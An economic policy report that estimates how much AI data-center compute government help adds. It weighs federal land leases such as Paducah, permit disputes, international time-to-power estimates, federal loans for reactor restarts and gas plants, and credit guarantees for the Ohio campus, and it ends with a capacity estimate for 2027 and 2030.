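Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that land is about 1 percent of the capital cost of an AI data center. At a national average of $244,000 an acre, a generous 250 acres for a 100-megawatt center would cost $61 million. So even free land would save a developer only a small share of the total cost. A federal site is valuable if it offers something scarcer than land, such as a power connection, or if it shortens the wait for permits.

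RAND's study of 31 candidate sites tested the first possibility. It covered 12 sites that the Department of War had offered for data center leases, 17 Energy Department sites and only two from private industry. The researchers rated the military sites on energy supply, the energy system, supporting inputs, environmental conditions and governance, using a framework from an earlier RAND report, *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026). They then modeled the present-value cost of powering a 1-gigawatt data center at each of the 31 sites under four generation scenarios, varying the amount of compute, the cost of capital and the cooling requirements.

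Sites in the Southwest did best in most scenarios and several in the Northeast consistently ranked at the bottom, but no site was cheapest under all conditions. Almost none had enough generation to supply a gigawatt. RAND found that at that scale, energy infrastructure costs about as much as building the data center. If that holds at Paducah, Brookfield's 30 percent would split into roughly $15 billion for the data center and $15 billion for its energy infrastructure.

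The study includes only two private sites, so it can't establish that federal land is worse supplied with power than private land. A private field in Texas usually has no spare gigawatt either. RAND's model also estimates costs, not opening dates, and a site with expensive power may still open soonest. The study does show that federal acreage shouldn't be counted as potential compute. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* reports that the Idaho laboratory alone has identified about 44,000 acres for AI projects. That is enough land for far more computing than anyone plans to power there.

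Paducah is better equipped than most sites, but the partners still plan 2 gigawatts of new gas generation there. The department expects to finish cleaning up the site in 2065, at a cost of about $17 billion, but plans to continue the cleanup alongside the new campus.

### Townsite: a shortcut that failed

Building on federal land can add legal delay as well as remove it. Townsite is a proposed data center on federal Bureau of Land Management land outside Boulder City, Nevada. Its developer, an affiliate of a Houston hedge fund, already had approval for a solar plant there and asked to build a data center instead. According to the Las Vegas television station KTNV, the bureau agreed without a new environmental assessment because it considered the two projects "essentially like" each other.

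Three residents and the Center for Biological Diversity appealed. The Interior Department's own appeals board found the projects "fundamentally dissimilar", concluded that the bureau had probably violated federal environmental law, and put the approval on hold. The bureau then withdrew the approval before a final ruling so it could reconsider.

Skipping a review saves time only if the approval survives. Suppose a review takes 12 months. If the bureau skips it and nobody overturns the decision, the developer gains 12 months. If an appeal succeeds after 9 months and the review then has to take place, the developer loses 9. With a probability p of a successful appeal, the expected saving in months is

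**12 × (1 − p) − 9 × p = 12 − 21p**

This is positive as long as p is below 57 percent, so a rational developer might take the shortcut with close to even odds in an appeal. But the average describes neither outcome well, and lenders may dislike the risk. Losing the permit would do much more harm to a campus with chips already installed than to one still being planned.

A developer on private land avoids this appeal if it needs no federal permit, though it may face a county board or a state court instead. Townsite is unusual because the bureau treated a data center as a minor change to a solar plant. The Energy Department's sites have gone through competitive tenders, and a full environmental review would make their approvals easier to defend. But Townsite could affect many other projects. According to KTNV, developers have at least 17 data center applications pending with the bureau across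 six Western states, and the Interior Department plans faster permits and shorter reviews.

The solar plant would have supplied power to the grid. If power is the scarcest input in Nevada, a data center that replaces the plant leaves less electricity for others, even if it brings its own supply. That loss should count as displacement, unless the solar plant would never have been built.

### Paducah beside the private campuses

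Abilene needs about 29 months from land clearing to full operation. Paducah is planned to be about one and a half times as large, so at Abilene's pace it would take 44 months. Counting from the July 2026 announcement, it would finish in early 2030. The planned completion in 2031 or 2032 is ten months to almost three years later.

Some of that gap comes from the choice of starting date. Abilene's timeline starts when bulldozers arrive, but Paducah's starts before the state has approved its power supply. If the approvals take a year, the shorter estimate of the gap disappears. Paducah also has to add a large gas plant, and Brookfield may have published cautious dates, whereas most of the dates for Abilene are for events that have already happened. A better comparison is a planned campus of similar size in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, where the developer plans 2.2 gigawatts on private land.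 Epoch AI projects that it will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents about three years after work began. Private campuses can also be slow. The first building in Shackelford County, Texas, is due two years after land clearing.

The time before construction is harder to compare, because private developers rarely publish when they started looking for a site and securing permits. The department took a year from naming the four sites to choosing developers for two of them. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permitting usually proceeds at several sites at once, and that specialist firms often complete it and then sell the finished site to a technology company. The buyer then avoids most of the wait, which the specialist firm has already gone through. A public tender for one named site can't proceed at several sites at once, which probably puts the federal program at a disadvantage.

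So far, none of this supports a positive m for the federal leases. A site could meet the original goal of operating by the end of 2027 only if it got all its approvals almost immediately and then matched the 13-month average for American projects with on-site power, so the four leases will probably add no compute before 2028. They might add capacity in the early 2030s if large powered sites remain scarce, because a lease could then provide a site that no private seller can offer.

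### Time to power in different countries

Differences between countries are larger. The table shows Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimates of how long a representative 100-megawatt data center takes to go from project approval to running its first chips.

| Country | Months | Evidence or main obstacle named in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | Largely the schedule of one project, Stargate UAE |
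| United States | 24 | 20 projects, plus industry sources |
| United Kingdom | 34 | Grid waits of about three years in Scotland and five or more elsewhere |
| South Korea | 40 | Frequent delays to grid improvements |
| Germany | 42 | One of Europe's most congested grids |

The authors based each country's figure on comparable projects there, finished or planned, and adjusted it using research on the country's power grid. As in the rest of their model, each figure averages a case with on-site power and a case that waits for the grid. The results are informed judgments rather than statistical averages. For the grid case in India, for example, the authors estimated 39 months, relying mainly on two Colt projects that took about three and a half years. They have moderate to high confidence in the American figure and less in the others.

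The starting point is less clear than the table suggests. The paper defines project approval as the point when a developer has its major permits and knows where its power will come from. In practice, it counts from the public announcement where possible, and otherwise from the reported start of construction. It argues that developers usually announce a data center only once they have a permit. That may be true of private firms, but governments often announce much earlier, as the Energy Department did at Savannah River.

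The estimates also leave out site selection and early permitting. This is reasonable, since the dates are seldom public, but much government help takes effect at these stages. A country could cut two years from its planning process and hardly move in the table. It could also look fast because its developers announce projects late. The figures are therefore useful for comparing how quickly countries build and connect approved projects, but they are a poor way to judge a permit reform.

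The American figure is for places where large data centers get built, such as Texas, rather than the country as a whole. The other figures are also based on an assumed favorable location in each country.

### What other governments have offered

Britain's main program is the AI Growth Zones, which are meant to deliver at least 6 gigawatts of AI-ready capacity by 2030. In its evidence for the policy, DSIT (2025), the British technology ministry, cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that the country could be 5 gigawatts short of compute by 2030 without intervention. That shortfall is the gap between projected demand and projected supply, so it does not measure how much capacity the zones would add. If private firms would have built 4 of the 6 gigawatts anyway, the zones would add 2 and the rest of the shortfall would remain.

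OpenAI has paused Stargate UK, its planned British project, so comparing only the sites now under construction would leave it out and make Britain look faster than it is. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that another British project, a 720-megawatt campus in Northumberland, will take nine years to become fully operational, in 2036, compared with two and a half years for the first phase of Stargate UAE, which is about twice the size. But the Northumberland campus should start running its first chips in 2030, about three years in, which is close to the British average in the table. The remaining six years or so may depend more on how fast the developer expects to find customers, or power, than on permits.

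The European Union plans five AI gigafactories with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each. A €20 billion fund would pay for about a third of their capital cost, which implies a total of around €60 billion. In *Built for Purpose?*, Sieker (2025) doubts that the gigafactories will have enough customers. In the United States, a leading AI company typically commits to using most of a large cluster, but Europe has only one such company, Mistral. He suggests that the gigafactories instead serve many smaller users and offer them technical support.

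If the five sites were fully built but only to the minimum, they would have about half the computing power of the Abilene campus. The program has also been slow. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, then delayed its formal call for proposals, and a year later no construction had begun. Mistral invested billions in data centers in Sweden and France without waiting for the program.

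If Sieker is right about demand, the gigafactories have a high tipping share, because private firms wouldn't build them unaided. But those firms would be holding back for lack of customers, so much of the added compute could sit idle. Added compute is more useful when a project already had users and was held back by something else, such as a permit. The same doubt applies to Paducah until Brookfield signs a tenant. American cloud companies often lease space in unfinished buildings, which gives the developer proof of demand before it spends most of the money.

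France has instead identified turnkey sites, where much of the preparation is already complete. This addresses the delays that hurt developers most, and it is cheap compared with subsidizing chips. Comparing how soon projects open on those sites and on others in France would probably overstate the benefit, because officials presumably picked places with good grid access, where projects would have opened sooner anyway. A fairer comparison would use sites that officials considered and narrowly rejected.

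In the Emirates, the government has offered energy, capital and speed, and Stargate UAE is the main result. Its partners announced it in mid-2025, around when construction began. Epoch AI expects the first 1.4 gigawatts by January 2028, or in the third quarter of 2027 if all goes well. The Emirati figure of 22 months depends largely on this schedule, so it is partly a forecast about a single unfinished project. It also doesn't account for the war between the United States and Iran. In their war scenarios, Phillips-Robins and colleagues add 6 to 12 months, and even the shorter delay would leave the Emirates behind the United States.

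### How much of the gap is government help?

The grid could account for most of the differences in the table. Suppose a data center with its own generators takes 18 months in both the United States and Germany. Averaging that with a grid wait of 30 months in the United States and 66 in Germany would produce the table's figures of 24 and 42. But a firm allowed to run gas turbines would open after 18 months in either country. On-site power probably takes longer in Germany than this assumes, but the example shows how much averaging can affect the comparison.

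Grid rules are government policy, though most apply to everyone and were not written to attract AI. Texas lets new power plants connect before it has finished upgrading its transmission lines and limits their output when the lines are full. It connects them in two to three years, compared with a typical five to seven elsewhere in the United States. That difference of at least two years is larger than the gap between the United States and Germany. In Germany, Frankfurt's many older data centers have also used up much of the local grid capacity.

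Weak demand could explain much of Europe's position, if Sieker is right, but South Korea looks different. In January 2026 the price of renting older Nvidia chips there was 23 percent above the level elsewhere, while most of the other countries in the Carnegie model were within 10 percent of one another. A high price is a sign that customers want more compute than the country has, so Korea's 40 months probably reflect obstacles to building. However, these prices were for running models, and developers can train models abroad.

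Capital matters less for the largest American companies, which can spend their own cash in any of these countries, than for local developers and public programs. The €60 billion implied by the gigafactory plan is about a tenth of what the biggest American technology companies expected to spend in 2026.

Chips add a limit that the host country doesn't control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that every AI project whose processors could be identified used American-designed ones. The US government can therefore delay a campus in the Gulf by refusing an export license, however quickly the local authorities work. If it grants the license, the compute is partly a result of American policy, so the Emirati government shouldn't get all the credit.

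The timing also suggests that government programs explain little of the present gaps. Britain's Growth Zones and the EU's gigafactories are too new to have had much influence on the projects behind the Carnegie estimates, and construction of the gigafactories had not begun. The Emirates are the most likely exception, because a state that can supply land, power and money together may well have saved Stargate UAE a year or more. But the Emirates' two-month lead over the United States in the table is well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

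The gaps between countries don't show the most that government help could achieve, either. A country with a slow grid has more reason to help developers, so Germany might be doing so and still come last. Removing an obstacle that delays projects by 18 months could help more than any existing program. The best evidence would come from changes within one country, for instance from comparing projects in British Growth Zones with similar ones outside them. Scottish and English sites would need separate comparisons, because their grid waits differ by two years or more.

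### What 775 foreign projects could test

A dataset from Richardson and colleagues could help with part of this. It covers 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth a combined $360 billion. For each project it lists, where available, the year of announcement, the investment, whether the owner is public, private or a partnership of the two, which governments took part, and any reported setback. About 12 percent had a setback, such as a delay, a cancellation or trouble finding customers. The most common causes were political or regulatory problems and shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips.

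A researcher could check whether projects with government support had fewer setbacks than private ones of the same type, size and year. The three forms of ownership are about equally common, so each group has roughly 260 projects. With a setback rate near 12 percent, a comparison of groups that size would reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points but could easily miss a smaller one. Dividing the projects further by country would leave most groups too small to use.

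A plain comparison of owners would also partly compare types of building, because nearly all the supercomputers were public or joint projects, while ordinary data centers were mostly private. The search was for "sovereign compute projects", which may have brought in more state-backed projects than a random sample would. The data include a setback only if someone reported it, which could make countries with an active press look worse. Recent projects could also look better because less has had time to go wrong.

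Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the programs in this comparison began, so the dataset can't be used to evaluate them, but it could serve as a baseline. The projects announced between 2020 and 2024 have now had at least two years to open. Researchers could look up each project again and add the dates of its permits, power connection and first operation. They could then use survival analysis, which accounts for unfinished and cancelled projects, to compare building times with and without government support.

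## Evidence from contracts: loans, guarantees and purchase commitments

Researchers can't compare building times until campuses open, but lenders and customers sign contracts years earlier. Those contracts can show how far a project had progressed before the government joined, and roughly what the government's help was worth to the owner. Most AI-related federal loans have gone to power plants and transmission lines rather than data centers, so their effect on compute also depends on who uses the electricity.

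### How guarantees and purchase commitments work

Lenders charge for the risk of losing their money. Suppose safe borrowers pay 4 percent interest, and a weaker one has a 10 percent chance of defaulting within the year, in which case the lender recovers 40 cents of each dollar lent. To earn 4 percent on average, the lender must charge a rate r such that

**0.9 × (1 + r) + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.04**

which gives 11.1 percent. With a government guarantee the lender can charge 4 percent, and the borrower saves $71 million a year on a loan of $1 billion. A borrower with only a 1 percent chance of default would have paid 4.65 percent without help, so a guarantee saves it about $6 million.

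The weak borrower benefits only if it doesn't default, which is nine times out of ten, so its saving is worth $64 million on average. The government should expect to lose the same amount, and taxpayers bear that cost. If lenders judge the risk correctly, a guarantee is a subsidy of that size. It can do more if lenders overestimate the risk or won't lend at any interest rate.

A purchase commitment works through revenue: once a customer has promised to buy, lenders are more confident that the owner will repay them.

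### Terms that show what caused a project

A guarantee can't have caused a project that private lenders had already financed in full, so the dates matter here as they do at Abilene. The difference between the interest rate banks offered without the guarantee and the rate with it shows how much the guarantee was worth.

Conditions precedent are requirements a borrower must meet before the lender pays out. If a bank's contract requires a federal guarantee, the bank was unwilling to lend on those terms without one. Federal loans have conditions too. In June 2026 the Department of Energy conditionally offered $17.5 billion for components of ten large reactors. Westinghouse and its partner on each project must both put in $500 million before they can draw on the loan, according to Power Magazine's *World’s Largest Energy Lender Steers Federal Financing Toward Baseload, Transmission, and Nuclear*.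 A signed private commitment is therefore weak evidence that the loan was unnecessary, because investors may have committed to get it.

The order of signatures has the same weakness, since a firm can sign with a customer because it expects a cheap loan later. The public record is also incomplete. The published copy of Constellation's *Loan Guarantee Agreement* (2025), for the Crane nuclear plant, omits information that the company treats as confidential.

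### Pricing a cheap loan

A loan below the market rate is worth the interest it saves, discounted to the present. If the borrower repays the principal at the end of n years and discounts future money at a rate k,

**value = loan × (market rate − loan rate) × [1 − (1 + k)⁻ⁿ] / k**

A $1 billion loan at two percentage points below the market rate saves the borrower $20 million a year in interest. If the full principal stays outstanding for 20 years, those savings are worth about $196 million today at a discount rate of 8 percent. If the borrower instead repays a twentieth of the principal each year, the balance shrinks and the value falls to $127 million.

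Such a loan determines whether a project goes ahead only if the project would otherwise fall short of breaking even by less than the loan's value. The typical American data center in the Carnegie model is far above breaking even, with a life cycle value of about $10 billion. To its owner, $196 million is worth about as much as opening three or four months sooner.

Recent federal loans seem to have discounts of less than two points. The table shows the savings that the borrowers or the department claim, divided by the size of each loan. The figures come from Latitude Media's *DOE's behemoth loan deal shields ratepayers from data center costs* and Rigzone's *AEP Texas Secures $3.26B DOE Loan* (2026).

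| Borrower | Loan ($ billion) | Claimed saving | Yearly saving as a share of the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Company (Georgia and Alabama) | 26.5 | Over $300 million a year | 1.1% |
| PG&E (California) | 15 | Over $100 million a year | 0.7% |
| AEP Texas | 3.26 | $685 million over 30 years | 0.7% |

The discount for AEP Texas is probably larger than 0.7 points at first, because the 30-year average includes years when the company has repaid part of the loan. Southern's figure applies once the company has drawn its full loan. These utilities can already borrow fairly cheaply, so the government's credit saves them little. At Southern's 1.1 points, the $1 billion loan in the example would be worth about $111 million.

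### The Crane restart

The Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, an 835-megawatt reactor that its owner shut down in September 2019 because it was losing money. Constellation, the present owner, announced in September 2024 that it would restart the reactor and sell the electricity to Microsoft (American Nuclear Society, *Crane restart boosted by $1B LPO loan*). A $1 billion federal loan for the restart closed 14 months later, in November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* puts the cost of the restart at $1.6 billion.

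The loan's terms also suggest that Constellation didn't need it. The Department of Energy's *EDF Project* explains that the department combined its conditional commitment and the closing in one step for the first time because Constellation was a strong borrower. Constellation backed the loan with its whole balance sheet, so the department would not rely on the reactor's earnings for repayment. A borrower that strong can usually get bank loans or sell bonds. Constellation (2025) claimed only that the loan would lower its cost of financing.

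A reactor of this size running 90 percent of the time produces about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year. Even a two-point discount, or $20 million a year, comes to only $3 per megawatt-hour. Microsoft could have made up for the lack of a discount by paying $3 more per megawatt-hour, and electricity is a small part of what an AI data center costs. The two companies may have expected federal help when they signed, but they probably would have gone ahead without it.

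A regulatory decision in 2026 may have mattered much more. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, had agreed to connect Crane from 2027 but warned that the transmission upgrades needed for its full output might not be ready until after 2030. On June 1 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid rights to Crane from two units of its Eddystone plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). If those 760 megawatts would otherwise have waited three years, the decision added as much as 2.3 gigawatt-years of electricity. The gain is probably smaller, because the grid could have taken part of Crane's output before the upgrades were finished. FERC wrote only that the transfer could "potentially" help.

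Some of that gain may reverse the effect of another federal action. Constellation had planned to close the two Eddystone units in 2025, but the energy secretary issued emergency orders to keep them running. If the units had closed on schedule, Constellation might have been able to move their grid rights to Crane without a waiver.

*NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (World Nuclear News, September 2026) reported that Constellation still expected to restart the reactor in 2027, ahead of schedule. The company was waiting for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve an exemption and three changes to its licence. If data centers used all of Crane's 835 megawatts, about 0.7 gigawatts would be left for IT equipment after cooling and losses, or less after accounting for the reactor's downtime.

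How much of that reaches AI chips is uncertain. Crane supplies the grid rather than a particular data center. The Daily Upside's *Regulator Helps Constellation Energy Fast-Track Three Mile Island Revival* lists Microsoft data centers in Pennsylvania, Chicago, Ohio and northern Virginia that need the power. Some of their servers do ordinary cloud computing, and the data centers can run on other electricity before Crane starts. The restart adds compute only where a shortage of generation would otherwise have kept a data center from connecting or forced it to run at less than full power.

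### Other reactors

The sequence at Crane is common. The table lists federal loans for restarts and for uprates, which raise the output of working reactors. WHYY's *U.S. is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* covers the three restarts, and The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B* covers most of the uprates.

| Project | Federal loan | Megawatts | Technology company | Expected power |
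|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane restart | $1 billion, closed | 835 | Microsoft | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold restart, Iowa | Up to $1.9 billion, closed | 615 | Google | 2029 |
| Palisades restart, Michigan | Up to $1.52 billion, closed | 800 | None | Not running in October 2026 |
| Constellation uprates | Up to $5 billion, conditional | About 1,100 | Google, Amazon, Meta | 2028 to 2032 |
| Vistra uprates, Pennsylvania and Ohio | Up to $4.2 billion, conditional | 433 | Meta | Probably the 2030s |

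The four projects backed by technology companies total about 3 gigawatts, enough for roughly 2.5 gigawatts of IT power. Only Crane and perhaps the first of the uprates should be running by the end of 2028. Vistra expects to file its NRC applications between 2029 and 2032.

Amazon signed its agreement with Constellation on September 30, 2026, and Google on October 6. The Vanguard USA reports that the department offered its loan on October 27. Meta promised to support Vistra's uprates nine months before Vistra received its loan offer. UA.News' *US DOE commits $5 billion in loans to Constellation*, relaying a TechCrunch article, reports that technology companies have already contracted for most or all of the extra output at seven of Constellation's eight plants. The eighth appears to be Dresden in Illinois, so the loan is most likely to determine whether an uprate goes ahead there. At the others,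 cheaper financing may mainly raise the profits of Constellation or its customers.

Of the restarted plants, Palisades is the most likely to have needed its loan to restart, because no technology company had promised to buy its power. The lack of such a buyer also makes it harder to attribute added AI compute to the loan.

### Gas plants and transmission lines

The largest federal loan package, totaling $26.5 billion, went to Southern Company's utilities in Georgia and Alabama in February 2026. The Department of Energy says the package will build or upgrade more than 16 gigawatts of generation. Only about 5 gigawatts of that is new gas. Another 6 gigawatts is nuclear power from uprates and license renewals, and renewals keep existing reactors running without adding capacity. Southern can draw the money until September 2033, according to Power Magazine's *Southern Co. Lands Largest Loan in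 DOE History*.

The department also expects the loans to save customers over $7 billion. Calculating a saving on interest requires assuming that Southern would otherwise have borrowed the same money at market rates and built the same things. In that case the loans added no generation, so the department cannot count both the full savings and the full 16 gigawatts as effects of its loans.

Other evidence suggests that the loan saved Southern money rather than making construction possible. A former loan official told Latitude Media that Southern could have closed the deal before January 2025 but asked the department to put it "on ice" to avoid associating it with the Biden administration. Southern presumably had other money to build with if it could wait more than a year for political reasons. The official added that it "doesn't really matter what it funds", because the utility blends the loan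 with the rest of its finances.

Cheaper loans could still let a utility build a little more if regulators limit what it can charge. Officials have frozen electricity rates in Alabama until 2027 and in Georgia until 2028. If each extra dollar of investment costs Southern 10 cents a year, the $300 million a year it saves on interest could support another $3 billion of investment, or just under 4 percent of its $81 billion five-year plan. The same share of the 5 gigawatts of new gas capacity would be about 0.2 gigawatts.

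Alliant Energy closed a similar $5.1 billion loan package in October 2026 for more than 2.6 gigawatts of new or upgraded capacity in Iowa and Wisconsin. The Vanguard USA's *DOE closes $5.1 billion loan package for Alliant Energy* (2026) notes that gas projects like the ones it funds have typically obtained conventional financing.

The gross figures are even larger for transmission lines. AEP Texas has letters of agreement for up to 41 gigawatts of new demand by 2030, according to Power Magazine's *DOE Closes $3.26 Billion Transmission Loan to AEP Texas*. That demand includes factories and oil fields as well as data centers, and developers abandon many such requests. A month after the loan closed, Texas paused grid approvals for data centers, so a lack of money was not the only thing delaying connections. AEP could probably have financed the lines itself at a higher rate and passed the cost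 on to its customers. The lines may add a good deal of compute, but most of it would probably have been added without the loan.

### The backstop that OpenAI asked for

None of these loans went to the owner of a data center. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could guarantee the debt for AI infrastructure. She said a guarantee "allows the financing to happen", lowers its cost and raises the loan-to-value ratio, the share of a project's value that lenders will finance (ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*). AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) reports that she suggested it because AI data centers have an uncertain lifespan, which makes them risky collateral.

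Friar withdrew the idea within hours and said that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). Both were responding to public criticism, so their statements are little evidence either way on whether guarantees would work.

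The US government has since supported OpenAI's power supply rather than its debt. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio, which SoftBank's SB Energy is developing partly on Energy Department land. The campus will rely on a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant that the US government will own and Japan will finance, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. Mint's *A $250 billion AI boost?* reports that Japan's investment is $33 billion and that the first 800 megawatts are expected in 2028.

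The plant is the most substantial federal help for any single AI campus so far, and it could add a lot of compute because power is the hardest thing to get for large sites. But it needs many scarce turbines, some of which would otherwise have gone to other projects, including other data centers.

### The case for guaranteeing weak borrowers

The Ohio campus also shows how much credit support a tenant with weak credit can need. OpenAI loses money and has no investment-grade credit rating, yet lenders would have to trust it to pay rent for 20 years. Nvidia therefore agreed to cover part of the value of the first 5 gigawatts if OpenAI leaves. Nvidia would pay up to $105 billion, but only after SB Energy had tried to find another tenant or sell the site. In return, Nvidia becomes the exclusive chip supplier for that half of the campus and gets a stake in SB Energy.

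A guarantee can let such a borrower borrow more, as well as save it interest. Suppose lenders will finance 61 percent of a data center, as JPMorgan did for the second phase at Abilene. A developer with $1 billion of its own can build about $2.6 billion worth. If a guarantee persuades lenders to finance 80 percent, the same $1 billion supports $5 billion of construction. The formula for pricing a cheap loan leaves out this effect because it assumes that the borrower could get the same loan at a higher rate.

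Banks have reportedly had trouble selling debt for the Stargate data centers. If so, that is the best evidence that a federal guarantee would matter. Banks that arrange a very large loan normally keep part of it and sell the rest to other investors. If the investors won't buy, the data center already has its money, but the banks have less room to lend to the next project with the same tenant. A federal guarantee would let investors buy the debt without relying on OpenAI or Oracle to pay. It would therefore do more for campuses that developers still want to build than for those whose debt is now hard to sell.

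Private guarantees also have limits. Nvidia first considered backing all 10 gigawatts in Ohio, at a cost of up to $250 billion. It later cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). The Free Press Journal attributes the change to investors' concerns. The second 5 gigawatts have no such backing yet. If Nvidia declines to extend its guarantee and lenders hold back, whether that half of the campus is built on time could depend on a federal guarantee.

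A guarantee can also relieve lenders of a risk they would have taken anyway. OpenAI got the Ohio lease without a federal guarantee because Nvidia took the risk, expecting to sell hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips for the first phase. If the government had offered a guarantee first, Nvidia and the lenders would probably have accepted it, and taxpayers would have carried the risk for a campus that would have been built anyway.

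Anthropic, Microsoft and Google also discussed access to the site with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Mint, and Microsoft and Google could have signed a lease without a guarantee. The credit support may therefore have affected which company gets the compute more than whether anyone builds it, as with the Abilene expansion that Microsoft took over. This argument is weaker for a campus so large or remote that no financially strong company wants it, and it would fail if lenders cut lending to the whole industry.

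### The government as a customer

A public purchase commitment could help a weak borrower as much as a guarantee does. *AI First*, a report for the progressive Climate and Community Institute (Yau, Haugen and colleagues, 2026), argues that federal procurement is propping up the AI industry's business model, particularly through military and surveillance work.

The best-known contracts are too small for that. In mid-2025 the Department of Defense awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In his post about the backstop, Altman predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would exceed $20 billion by the end of that year. Even if the department had paid OpenAI the full $200 million in one year, it would have supplied less than 1 percent of that revenue.

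The sum is just as small when converted into compute. OpenAI's reported $30 billion-a-year deal with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts comes to about $6.7 billion per gigawatt a year. At that price, $200 million rents 30 megawatts for a year, and all four contracts together would rent 120 megawatts. To fill a 1-gigawatt campus, the government would have to spend more than thirty times the value of one contract every year. These contracts are only part of federal spending on AI, and classified purchases could be considerably larger.

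There is no sign that any of the large American campuses depended on a public buyer. OpenAI and Microsoft are the users at Abilene and the other Stargate sites. Lenders also care less about a buyer's total spending than about a long commitment to a particular building. Federal agencies find such commitments hard to make because Congress usually funds them one year at a time.

Brookfield was still looking for customers for the Paducah campus in July 2026, so a federal agency could sign a long lease for part of it before the construction loans close. If the lenders made that lease a condition precedent, it would be good evidence that a public buyer had made the loans possible.

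## Adding up the evidence: a range for the additional compute

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much AI compute all forms of government help add in the United States. The closest is the Carnegie model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, which estimates what a delay or a lost tax break costs the owner of one data center. The range below is this report's own calculation. It covers capacity that opens from January 2025 onward, and the baseline is a United States with the same ordinary taxes and laws but no special help for data centers.

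Yau and colleagues make the broader claim that the whole buildout results from political decisions, including tax rates and the absence of regulation. A baseline that leaves ordinary taxes and laws in place can't test that claim.

### How much AI capacity there is

Epoch AI's latest total is 15.7 gigawatts of IT power at 99 AI data centers. In November 2026 it estimated that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Dividing the total by that share gives about 35 gigawatts worldwide, with a range of 20 to 52. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the share is of compute rather than power, and the sites Epoch AI misses probably have older chips that use more power for the same work.

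Chip sales provide a check. According to Epoch AI, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of facility power. That is roughly 23 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by then and that about 16 million were running, so about 18 gigawatts of IT power were in use. It also projects that world compute will roughly triple again in 2026. OpenAI's compute per watt has been rising by about a third a year. If that holds for everyone, tripling the compute takes 2.25 times the power, and about 40 gigawatts of IT power will be in use at the end of 2026. The count of sites gives nearly the same figure if it grows at that rate until December.

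The American share is less certain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put it at around 75 percent of high-performance AI compute in 2025, while Epoch AI assumed 50 percent of all AI capacity in an earlier projection. If the share is 60 percent, the United States has about 21 gigawatts now and will have 24 at the end of 2026.

The world will have about 60 gigawatts by the end of 2027 if it adds as much that year as in 2026, and 90 if growth continues at 2.25 times a year. The calculation uses 75, of which 45 are American. Reaching 75 would require adding 35 gigawatts in 2027, which would cost about $1.3 trillion at Epoch's $38 billion per gigawatt. That is plausible given what the largest cloud companies may spend, but the 75-gigawatt estimate may still be too high, since developers had begun work on less than half of the large projects scheduled for 2027.

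The calculation for 2030 assumes the world keeps adding 35 gigawatts a year, reaching a total of 180, with 108 of those in the United States. Epoch argues that spending can't keep growing at recent rates without an economic transformation, but that the stock of compute would grow for years even if spending stayed flat.

### The capacity that got help

Many campuses receive several kinds of help. In Pike County, Ohio, federal officials convened the investors, the Department of Energy is providing land, and the US government will own the gas plant. In draft terms from November, Pike County (2026) also offers a 15-year exemption from property tax on each of up to 17 buildings, in return for payments of $1.5 billion. Counting the campus under each of these four forms of help would count its 10 gigawatts as 40, so the table counts each project once, under its main form of help. The figures are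 gigawatts of IT power open at the end of the year, with the part that opens during that year in brackets.

| Main form of help | Projects | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | Abilene phase two and six later Stargate sites | 2.6 (2.0) | 6.6 (0) |
| Federal land | Pike County, Paducah, Savannah River, two Army bases | 0.1 (0.1) | 5.3 (2.5) |
| Loans and grid decisions for power plants | Crane, Duane Arnold, uprates, new gas plants | 0.7 (0.7) | 3.3 (1.0) |
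| State tax breaks and general permitting | All other US AI capacity opened since January 2025 | 37 (18) | 88 (17.5) |
| Total | | 40 (21) | 103 (21) |

The last row is the growth in American capacity from about 5 gigawatts, the baseline in Epoch's earlier projection, minus the other three rows. It is so large because most states exempt data centers from sales tax. It also includes the computing federal agencies buy, which is too little to need its own row.

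The six later Stargate sites have a planned 8.4 gigawatts of facility power, or 6 gigawatts of IT power. At Abilene's pace, a little over half of that capacity would be running by the end of 2027. But the Shackelford County site is progressing more slowly than Abilene did, so the table assumes that only a third will be running by then. All six sites should be complete by 2030.

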